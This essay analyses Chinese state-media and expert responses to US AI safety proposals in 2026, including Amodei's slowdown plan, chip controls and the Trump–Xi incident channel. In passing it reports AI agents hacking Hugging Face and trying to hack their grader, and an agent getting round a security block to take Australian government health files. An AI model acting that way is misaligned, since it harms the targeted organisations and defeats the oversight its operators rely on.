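The Cairo Review essay, published outside China's state-affiliated media, makes the fullest case that chip controls prevent safety cooperation. It argues that global safeguards cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American policy keeps them out, which could have grave consequences for efforts to reduce existential risk. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

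Ding argues more narrowly that governments may one day want to verify AI agreements with features built into chips, and that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate on this. Ding doesn't explain why, but if China used only its own chips, it would have little reason to accept American verification hardware. Anthropic replies that a large lead would give the United States more influence over Chinese safety practice. Ding isn't convinced that such a lead produces safer outcomes.

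Chen and Li warn that mistrust could damage safety testing. Their example is Anthropic's refusal to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, but that is a problem between an American company and an ally and has little to do with Chinese access to chips. While threatening countermeasures, the commerce ministry's spokesperson noted that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI and said that China was willing to take part constructively. This suggests that controls needn't stop all cooperation, although an agreement to talk is still far from joint testing.

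The charge that safety is a pretext is clearest in a June 2026 *Global Times* commentary responding to a different Anthropic document. Anthropic had reported that AI was writing most of its code, warned that self-improving systems might escape human control, and called for a global slowdown. Chen Jing (2026), in *AI巨头喊"刹车",小心被算计* (roughly, "AI giants shout 'brake': beware of being schemed against"), noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier. The commentary compared a slowdown to carbon quotas, arguing that rich countries had industrialised first and then limited everyone's emissions, and that leading AI companies would now set limits on computing power that kept latecomers from catching up.

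This is a fair objection to a badly designed agreement, since a limit that freezes the present ranking favours whoever is ahead, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Chen Jing also argues that self-improving AI is speculation and far from reality, and calls fears for human survival absurd. Three months later Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, took the technology's growing power seriously. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expected AI to match or surpass that work within six months to a year. Liu shared Chen Jing's distrust of Anthropic and wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone.

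Chen Jing mentions human survival, but only to dismiss the fear. Both articles by Liang and Hu, the comment by Tang and Hu and the Fudan centre's essay do not mention catastrophic risk, and the commerce ministry refers only to "challenges and risks". Catastrophic risk was part of the accusation, so they could easily have addressed it. Anthropic had argued in February that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons, and that publishing such models would spread the danger beyond any government's control. The Chinese replies defended the right to distil and to publish, but did not answer the point about weapons.

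## The Global Times reply to Dario Amodei's call to slow AI, September 2026

In June 2026 Chen Jing told *Global Times* readers that fears for human survival were absurd. Three months later the newspaper reported such fears as foreign news, relaying an Axios story of 8 September about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The researchers didn't call the danger imminent, but said the technology was moving much faster than expected. Cowhig (2026) translated the Chinese report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* and set it beside a *New York Times* article about Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the day of the Axios story, Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because "neither company is acting responsibly".

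Alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan to slow AI development.

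### Amodei's case for slowing down

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that as recently as January, Dario Amodei had argued that slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He wrote that this acceleration, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

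His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing as AI improved.

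Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He didn't ask them to stop training models. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

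The plan has three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

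### The conditions for China

Amodei set a limit on how far democracies should slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the limit as the size of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which would allow the lead to shrink to nothing. Reuters reported a stricter condition, that any slowdown should preserve the lead. Amodei's reason for the limit was that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

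Amodei therefore asked for three measures. He wanted Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. He also wanted it to crack down on distillation, and he wanted companies to protect their models' parameters from theft. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He reasoned that they would make a slowdown possible, because a longer lead would allow a longer delay.

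Amodei also proposed talks. Radio France Internationale reported in Chinese that he had compared them to the Cold War's strategic arms limitation negotiations. (An overseas Chinese site reposted the report under a headline that translates roughly as "He is bent on finishing Beijing off".) The next day he told CBS that in the long run everyone should agree on a speed limit for AI. He admitted he didn't know whether this was possible, because everybody wants to get ahead and the military advantage is so large. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (Guancha.cn, 2026) gave Chinese readers a fairly full account of these terms, including his demand for strict verification.

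### The commentary in Chinese

The *Global Times* published its unsigned commentary on 13 September. The social media account of *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, republished it as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The headline means roughly "Targeting Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script".

The writer begins by comparing Amodei's plan to a campaign against "involution", a popular Chinese word for competition that exhausts everyone and benefits nobody. The writer calls this resemblance a disguise and argues that a close reading of the essay reveals many clauses meant to contain China. In the writer's account, Amodei would first cut off China's supplies and widen the gap, and then, on certain conditions, seek to negotiate a joint slowdown. The commentary lists all three restrictions correctly.

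Amodei stated openly that he wanted to widen the American lead, so the *Global Times* is wrong to say that he "hides" this aim. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the paper, wrote a day later that the aim was public and strong. The commentary does not mention the Hugging Face attack, AI's growing part in building AI, or the evaluators whom Anthropic had promised to admit. Chinese readers therefore learned what Amodei wanted to do to China without learning why he had become frightened.

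The writer then concedes that rapid progress in AI has "indeed" brought safety risks, ethical hazards and crises of technological loss of control, and that these are a problem for all humanity. The Chinese phrase for loss of control refers to technology escaping control, which is closer to what safety researchers mean by the term than Cai Cuihong's warning about military miscalculation. The concession is also a clear change from Chen Jing's commentary in June, although the two pieces may have had different writers and the newspaper didn't announce a change of position.

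After a one-sentence concession, the Global Times accuses Amodei of turning a technical problem into a political one and abandoning the idea that countries should govern technology together. It says Amodei's real aim is to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, as with Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. This goes too far, because the same commentary has just said that Amodei wants to negotiate with China, even if on terms that Beijing would dislike.

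The Global Times reply ends by arguing that nobody can simply leave China out, because it is one of the largest and most open suppliers in the world's AI ecosystem. Cutting it off from the industry, the reply argues, would greatly raise the costs of trial and error and the danger of losing control. The writer concludes that a slowdown that excludes China has already lost its point.

### What reached English readers

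Most foreign readers probably learned of the commentary from a Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Reuters called the commentary an editorial and translated the Chinese word for "script" as "playbook". It quoted the accusations and the warning that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control". But Reuters left out the sentence that calls loss of control a problem for all humanity, and didn't mention that the writer had acknowledged Amodei's offer to negotiate. The *Global Times* therefore sounded more dismissive of the danger in English than in the original Chinese.

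The newspaper's own English report, which People's Daily Online republished on 14 September, counted twelve mentions of China in Amodei's essay. It quoted more of the essay than the commentary had, including his statement that a global slowdown would need Chinese cooperation. Its criticism drew on interviews with three Chinese specialists and on doubts from the BBC, *The Atlantic* and an American investor. Readers could see what Amodei had offered China, but the main accusation was now commercial interest.

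In a Western report, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) writes that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan cites a *Global Times* story, apparently the one that People's Daily Online republished. That story's section on criticism of Amodei quotes the three specialists, the investor and Western media, but no ministry official. Reuters doesn't mention the ministry either. The attribution may have another source, but it is too uncertain to use as evidence of the government's position.

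In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Guo more likely meant fear of China than fear of AI, because Chen presents the remark as an answer to what Amodei had said about China, and a complaint about fear of AI would have contradicted the previous day's commentary. Guancha.cn also quoted another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objecting to smears against China, but Mao spoke on 11 September, a day before Amodei published.

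### The follow-up articles

Xiang Ligang, a veteran telecoms commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a slowdown needs China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. The two aims are in tension but compatible, since Washington and Moscow signed arms agreements while each tried to stay ahead of the other. But Amodei needs to explain why China would negotiate in good faith with a country that is openly trying to weaken its position first.

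In Chen Qingrui's story, Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, made a more useful criticism, saying that American officials feared China would catch up if they slowed down or regulated, and that containing China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Donald Trump's remarks the day before fit this criticism. Asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that whoever wins AI wins. Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. The industry analyst Ma Jihua repeated the familiar claim that the United States could not constrain China's progress.

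Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who saw the same purpose in Amodei's slowdown and in House Speaker Mike Johnson's refusal to consider a moratorium. Both men did say that America must stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether companies should regulate themselves, and that disagreement affects how safely anyone builds AI. In Britain, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) attacked the plan for helping China instead.

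Hu Xijin accepted more of Amodei's case than any of the other writers. The title of his article, *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026), calls the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI, but Hu said he believed that Amodei wanted to remove the risk, and he described loss of control as imminent. He noted that almost everyone he knew who used OpenClaw, an AI agent, ran it on a separate computer for fear that it would steal passwords or do something unexpected. He nevertheless thought Amodei also wanted to hold back Chinese AI. Hu argued that American companies needed China to slow down as well, because Chinese models were far cheaper and, by the estimate he used, only three to six months behind.

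Hu put China first mainly because AI still operates within geopolitics, where governments matter more than machines. Bauschard accuses Amodei of making a similar assumption from the American side. He says Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but treats the same systems as weapons that ordinary states can control when he discusses China.

On 20 September Guancha.cn (2026), in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰*, called it absurd that many American AI executives and researchers seemed to fear China's rise more than human extinction. The article draws heavily on *The Guardian*, and its examples include Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for a government crash programme and Eric Schmidt's idea of threatening rival AI projects. It also repeats a point from one of *The Guardian*'s experts, that Anthropic had tied together AI safety and economic competition, which governments could discuss separately.

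Guancha.cn's accusation is partly fair, since Amodei does make safety depend on the American lead. He would answer that he fears both dangers and that a Chinese lead would worsen the first. But the article has a similar gap. It lists the concerns of China's government and AI industry as legal compliance, social governance and healthy development. It describes extinction as something Americans neglect, but doesn't say that Chinese officials give it priority.

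### Does a commercial motive discredit the warning?

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, explained in the *Global Times* report how frightening descriptions of AI can make money. If people believe that a technology will settle national security and the future of civilisation, they start to see its maker as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. The company gains political importance, rivals find it harder to enter the market, and investors value it more highly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had called in May for practical cooperation on safety, added that cheap open-source Chinese models threatened Anthropic's business.

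American critics described the same interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. David Sacks, Trump's former lead official on AI, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they were free to slow down by themselves.

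As with Anthropic's policy paper in May, a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the claim is right, but it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on Amodei's word, and there is some. The Hugging Face attack happened at a rival company, and an outside evaluator, METR, investigated it. Coxon criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and had given up his job there. Chen Qingrui's story lists four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The owners of those systems could contradict the company if it had invented the cases.

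The charge is stronger against claims that outsiders can't check. Amodei's estimate that a swarm could seize the internet in 6 to 12 months rests largely on his judgement of how fast unreleased models will improve, and his company may gain if governments believe it. Readers have good reason to want a second opinion. The charge is also stronger against his proposals on China, which would hurt Anthropic's competitors, than against his promise to let evaluators into his own company, which exposes Anthropic to embarrassment. Liu described how companies profit from exaggeration but still said that long-term risks deserved serious attention.

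Karpf's conclusion is more modest than the Chinese one and easier to defend. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why anyone should trust the industry to police itself. His argument supports public regulation of the danger, whereas the Chinese specialists cited Amodei's motives mainly to reject limits on China.

### Can a slowdown work without China?

The commentary's argument about exclusion is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A system that escapes human control is dangerous whichever country built it. If American companies stop short of a dangerous capability and a Chinese laboratory reaches it six months later, their restraint has delayed the danger by six months.

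A rough calculation shows how difficult this is for Amodei. If the American lead is six months, the upper end of Hu's estimate, and American companies slow down enough to gain one year over the next three, they would make 24 months of progress at today's speed in 36 months. Chinese laboratories would draw level if they made 30 months of progress in the same time. To prevent that, the restrictions would have to slow them by more than a sixth. To keep the full six-month lead, Washington would have to slow them by a third. Chip controls may achieve this, but their record so far does not guarantee it.

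The timing is also awkward, because Amodei expects the restrictions to widen the American lead over three to five years, but his most alarming forecast is for the next 6 to 12 months. In that first year, American companies could slow down by little more than their present lead allows.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives Amodei's call some support. Parrack argues that the American advantage is larger than the gap of a few months between American and Chinese models suggests, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI systems do more of the research, more computing power means more artificial researchers and more experiments, so the country could slow down for a while and still stay ahead. This is a good answer to concerns about losing the race, but it does less to address concerns about losing control of AI, because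 a Chinese laboratory can have an accident while behind the United States.

The *Global Times* commentary doesn't explain how exclusion would raise the danger. Countries that don't share accident reports may repeat each other's mistakes, which is perhaps what the phrase about trial and error means. A laboratory short of chips might also use most of them to make its models more capable, leaving few for safety tests. But it will probably take longer to build a dangerous system. The commentary treats exclusion from the chip trade and exclusion from safety talks as one thing, but only exclusion from talks clearly makes a joint slowdown harder. Amodei proposed exclusion from the chip trade and offered talks, though on terms that might keep China away.

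The Chinese replies don't mention that if China is too capable to leave out of a slowdown, its companies would have to accept speed limits, outside evaluators or checks on their computing power, as American companies would.

| Reply | What it grants about the danger of AI | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* commentary, 13 September | Loss of control is a problem for all humanity | Joint governance of technology |
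| Guo Jiakun, quoted by Chen Qingrui | Nothing in the quoted remark | Open and inclusive development |
| Xin Qiang, quoted by Chen Qingrui | Long-term risks are losing attention | Common rules that don't lock in a lead |
| Hu, 14 September | Loss of control is imminent | Vigilance towards Amodei |
| Guancha.cn, 20 September | Extinction is a risk that Americans neglect | Shared benefits and cooperation |

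The Chinese writer Li Yuhua (2026) considered such limits but rejected them. In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”*, Li compared the offer of a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the hosts planned to kill their guest. Li argued that if China stays away, Americans will accuse it of refusing responsibility for safety. If it joins, the model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification will probably follow standards that American industry already uses, and these could make it harder for China to catch up.

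Li's worry is reasonable, but even together with the commentary's complaint it doesn't justify rejecting every arrangement. The commentary objects to a slowdown that excludes China, while Li objects to one that includes it. Xin's condition suggests a compromise, since rules that don't lock in a lead could limit both countries and still let China help write the tests. Peter Salib, who with Simon Goldstein had earlier proposed a joint laboratory, partly agrees. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would still threaten trade restrictions, but to bring about a mutual deal.

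### Amodei's answer

Amodei had anticipated some of this criticism. He wrote that his three steps need not come strictly in order, so the commentary's summary, in which China suffers first and negotiates later, simplifies his plan. But the summary has some basis, because he also wanted any near-term global slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. He argued that China might promise to slow down and then not do it, and that an American government that had already held back its own companies would find out too late.

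*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile article, reports that Amodei told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China" but denied promoting an AI Cold War. Barten's treaty proposal had warned that a country facing domination might attack its rival's AI projects. Bauschard raises the same danger and adds that China might also act against Taiwan. If so, a larger American lead would give more time for safety work but also raise the risk of war.

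On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Most of the essay concerns American legislation, including audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

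Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, thinks this gives China too small a role. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Washington would try to slow China down only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

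Lifland's sequence avoids what the *Global Times* objected to most, which was imposing restrictions first and holding talks afterwards. It would also test the newspaper's argument in practice, because a Chinese government that wanted to be part of the slowdown would have to say which limits it would accept and how Americans could check them.

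## Editorials around the Trump–Xi summits, September–November 2026

Ten days after the *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a Cold War script, Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit. Around the visit, Chinese outlets published a series of articles that supported working with the United States on AI safety. The articles still repeated most of the outlets' complaints about American policy, so readers have to distinguish each writer's fears about AI systems from their resentment of Washington.

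### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI. In Washington in late September, they set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. American officials called this dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

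In Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi accepts that the two countries compete in AI. He says they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", prevent misuse and keep the technology under human control. Comparing later articles with these phrases shows how much their writers simply took from the official account.

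The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI always under human control. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

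### Shared danger and barriers to entry

The more cooperative tone appeared before Xi arrived. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), an unsigned GT Voice column of 18 September, starts from a poll at a Yale School of Management event, where 93% of the chief executives attending called AI safety threats real. Because they came from various industries, the columnist concludes that the worry has spread beyond technology circles.

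The column's main argument is that no country can deal with the risks alone, because models, computing power and open-source software cross borders. On this view, one country's controls can't stop technology from spreading, confrontation leaves gaps in global governance, and the United States and China have to cooperate because they lead the field.

This reasoning is sound for accidents that affect everybody, but the claim about spreading technology complicates the columnist's case. If governments can't stop AI from crossing borders, they can't easily stop a dangerous open-weight model either, even when they agree on the rules. Joint rules would have to restrain laboratories in both countries before they release a model. The columnist wants both powers "under one common safety framework" but doesn't say what the framework would require.

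The column also accuses leading American companies of using stories about AI risk to raise barriers to entry, and people in Washington of using a "China AI threat" as a pretext for tighter chip controls. Safety rules can protect large companies, since an audit that costs a few million dollars is a small expense for OpenAI but might ruin a start-up. But a common framework would impose the same kind of costs, and the columnist doesn't explain how to tell a safety rule from a barrier to entry. One possible test is whether the burden grows with a model's capability, since such a rule falls most heavily on the leading companies.

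The columnist describes no dangerous system, though the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier, and comes closest to warning about autonomous AI in hoping that humanity will keep the final say. The columnist also repeats the foreign ministry's line about "fear-mongering" and makes a charge of pretext similar to the one the newspaper made on 13 September. The column insists on cooperation more emphatically than the earlier piece but takes the same view of American motives.

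### Race language and the security dilemma

The Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná made a more careful case in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest article in the issue of 15 October. Paraná expects China and the United States to keep competing because AI matters so much to their economies and security. He asks how they can govern that competition while their research and supply chains remain connected.

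Paraná argues that race language isn't politically neutral, because in the United States it supports demands for more data centers and energy, flexible regulation, and protection for American frontier companies' position. His example is OpenAI's statement that America "can and must win". He grants that the rivalry is real, but says race narratives can become "performative", meaning they help create what they describe. If each government assumes any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both.

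He compares the result to a security dilemma, in which one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival can't be sure the step is defensive, and the rival's own precautions then alarm the first state. In Paraná's version, American restrictions push China towards self-reliance. Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions and faster development, so the two can escalate even if neither government wants to.

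The stag hunt helps make the claim about language more precise. In the worked example for Babic and Wong's argument, a country does better by cooperating only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above two thirds. Suppose both governments start with an estimate of 70%, and a year of speeches about winning lowers each estimate to 60%. Both will now race, although the payoffs haven't changed. Paraná can accept what Babic and Wong had to show, that the two countries would gain more from cooperation, and still explain why they don't cooperate.

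The opposite American and Chinese reactions to DeepSeek fit Paraná's account, although China's push for its own chips began before the controls. AI also makes a security dilemma hard to escape, because a data center that runs hospital software can train military models too, and a rival can't tell its purpose from outside.

More seriously, some of the alarm reflects a correct reading of the other side's aims. In a pure security dilemma, both states want only to be safe, but Trump and Amodei openly wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Huang Ping saw AI as a "knockout game". When a government does want to stay ahead, better communication may only confirm its rival's fears.

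Paraná proposes communication about incidents, exchanges on cyber risks and misuse, and a shared understanding of where humans must remain in control. These remedies suit the part of the problem that comes from misjudgement. The last one concerns the AI systems themselves, but the escalation he describes comes from governments reacting to each other.

### From a robotics investment to systems beyond the rules

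*Imperative to keep door open for dialogue* (2026), China Daily's editorial of 8 October, begins with the US Treasury's $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent company of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. A foreign company that Amidi controls had put about $92,000 into a Shanghai robotics firm, and Amidi hadn't filed the required notice. The fine was the first civil penalty under an American program that screens investment abroad in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

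The editors take the fine as a sign that the two countries are building separate technological systems. They think separation makes little sense in robotics, where the United States is strong in models and software and China in batteries, motors and sensors. They use this division of strengths to argue for cheaper and more innovative machines, whereas Fu Ying had used nearly the same one in Paris to argue for safer AI.

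The fine is weak evidence that American policy hardened after the summit. The Treasury imposed it in July and only announced it on 7 October. The editors acknowledge that Amidi's offence was failing to report the investment, not making it.

About halfway through, the editorial turns to autonomous systems. The editors write that governments can use investment reviews to control a company's ownership, export controls to choose which buyers receive chips, and antitrust rules to allow or block mergers. But none of these tools, they argue, deals with increasingly autonomous systems that make decisions "neither their creators nor regulators anticipated". They add that tomorrow's "monsters" may simply be systems more autonomous than today's rules assume, rather than hostile machines.

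This is a real concern about loss of control, closer to the technical problem than anything in the GT Voice column. The editorial doesn't mention extinction or describe how much damage such a system could do.

The editorial links investment screening to the safety of autonomous systems too readily, though. Screening was never intended to make those systems safe, so its failure to do so isn't a reason to abolish it. The editorial would need to show that such barriers make safety talks less likely to succeed, yet the summit had just produced an agreement to talk while the barriers were in place.

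The editors are more persuasive about self-regulation. On 29 September the heads of leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The editors call this useful, but say that companies want to avoid falling behind as much as they want to demonstrate safety, so "Trust us" won't be enough. The same reasoning applies to Chinese companies, but the editorial doesn't discuss their regulation or say what should replace voluntary promises. It supports only the dialogue and the incident channel, which the governments had already agreed on.

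### The hotline and Hinton's argument

China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, gave much more attention to dangerous AI. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the text of a current affairs programme, published on 5 October, asks whether China and the United States have reached an AI turning point. Much of it is about American systems going wrong.

In one case, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data in June when a security measure blocked it. The agent found another way in, obtained internal files from a government health portal and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The programme also cites a CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence just in time. Other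 topics include Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face attack and a YouGov survey in which half of respondents worried that AI might lead to human extinction.

A state broadcaster is a weak source for American military accidents, but viewers could trace this story to CNN, and OpenAI had publicly apologised for the Australian break-in. The choice of cases is also revealing, because none involves a Chinese system. Chinese AI comes up later, when a British commentator praises developers for opening their code to the world.

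The programme compares the new incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, whom the programme shows describing discussions about a similar mechanism. The programme then explains that the red telephone was actually an encrypted telegraph link. Washington and Moscow had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 without a quick way to communicate. They signed a memorandum in Geneva in June 1963, and the line opened that August.

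Geoffrey Hinton argues that rival countries would cooperate on AI because none of them wants it to take over. He compares this to the height of the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets disagreed about a great deal but worked together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one.

Hinton's premise is hard to dispute, and it gives even a hawkish government a reason to talk. But a government can want to avoid a disaster and still risk one. In 1963 each government knew that launching its missiles would probably destroy it too, whereas a government funding an AI project may oppose an AI takeover but believe that its own laboratory is careful enough to prevent one. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest as a case for sharing warnings and accident reports. An agreement to slow down also requires both governments to believe that their own systems are dangerous.

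The Australian case illustrates a practical weakness in the hotline comparison. The 1963 line let leaders ask each other about military actions, and each leader could normally find out what his own forces were doing. In an AI incident, the government may know nothing because the company hasn't noticed the problem. OpenAI took about two months to find the break-in and several more weeks to report it. A faster line between governments would not have shortened either delay unless companies also had to monitor their agents and report what they found. A hotline also doesn't limit competition, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing into the 1980s despite the 1963 line.

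The programme criticises Washington more harshly than *China Daily* does. Citing unnamed analysts, it claims that light regulation is meant to protect American technological dominance, not to control risk. It adds that refusing multilateral cooperation and excluding China are central to how the United States keeps its monopoly. This claim is hard to reconcile with the programme's opening news that Washington had just agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China.

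The programme then returns to the danger itself with Yoshua Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council, in which he names catastrophic misuse, excessive concentration of power and loss of human control. The closing question is whether countries will fit "guardrails" and "brakes" to AI or run a race and lower an iron curtain. By contrast, China Daily had responded two weeks earlier to Silicon Valley's call for a slower pace with a piece headlined *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026).

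### Proposals that officials could use

Two researchers at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua were more specific than any of the editorial writers. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), a news story published during the Washington visit, Sun Chenghao separates the competition over chips, models and export controls from the risks both countries share, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents.

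Sun wants each government to name the departments responsible, open regular channels between them, and arrange discussions between officials and technical experts. Sun also wants the two sides to decide which incidents require notification. Sun's colleague Zhou Bo similarly wants clear conditions for making contact in a crisis.

The channel's usefulness would depend on the definition of an incident. The Hugging Face attack began inside one private company's test and damaged another private company in the same country. A rule that covered only attacks on governments, or only harm that crossed a border, would have excluded it, although it was among the year's clearest warnings about autonomous agents. But a very broad rule would require each government to tell its main rival about weaknesses in its best systems.

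| Text | Concern about AI systems | Complaint about US policy | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Voice column, 18 September | Shared risks, none described | Risk stories used to raise barriers and justify chip controls | A common safety framework, with no contents given |
| Paraná in *Beijing Review*, 15 October issue | Where human control must remain | Race language that serves American companies; restrictions that feed a spiral | Incident communication; exchanges on cyber risk and misuse |
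| State broadcaster, 5 October | Agents that break into systems; military errors; AI takeover | Weak self-regulation; exclusion of China | The agreed dialogue and incident channel |
| *China Daily* editorial, 8 October | Decisions that nobody anticipated | Barriers to investment; reliance on voluntary promises | The agreed dialogue and incident channel |

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The complaints continued through the autumn. On 15 October, GBA Review, the social media account that had carried Huang Ping's "knockout game" article, published Mei Yang's *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026). Mei Yang claims in the title that America is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. The article responded to a set of American measures, including Trump's order of 29 September that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

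In early November, Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) quoted a visiting specialist on digital identity who said the world needs "constructive cooperation" between the two countries. The reporter set this beside Washington's order days earlier that federal civilian agencies remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

*China Daily* responded to Bessent in an editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a week before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent had said he hoped the leaders' meetings there would advance the AI dialogue and help both sides avoid misjudgements. *China Daily* supported the dialogue but called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It wanted cooperation to come first and competition to stay within limits.

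On 20 November, the day after the heads of state of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, the state news agency Xinhua published *Shenzhen "peace summit" underscores shared responsibilities of major countries* (2026). The commentary opens with a call for major countries to "build bridges, not barriers" and to protect peace. Neither the headline nor the opening mentions AI. The call for cooperation sounds much like September's, but it now concerns relations among the great powers.

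### New argument or official diplomacy?

The timing of the articles is good evidence that diplomacy shaped their tone. The hostile replies to Amodei came in mid-September, and the friendlier articles appeared around Xi's visit. The May summit had produced a similar effect. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a column of 4 June, described joint work on AI as a concrete step towards carrying out what Trump and Xi had agreed. Three weeks later, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry despite that agreement.

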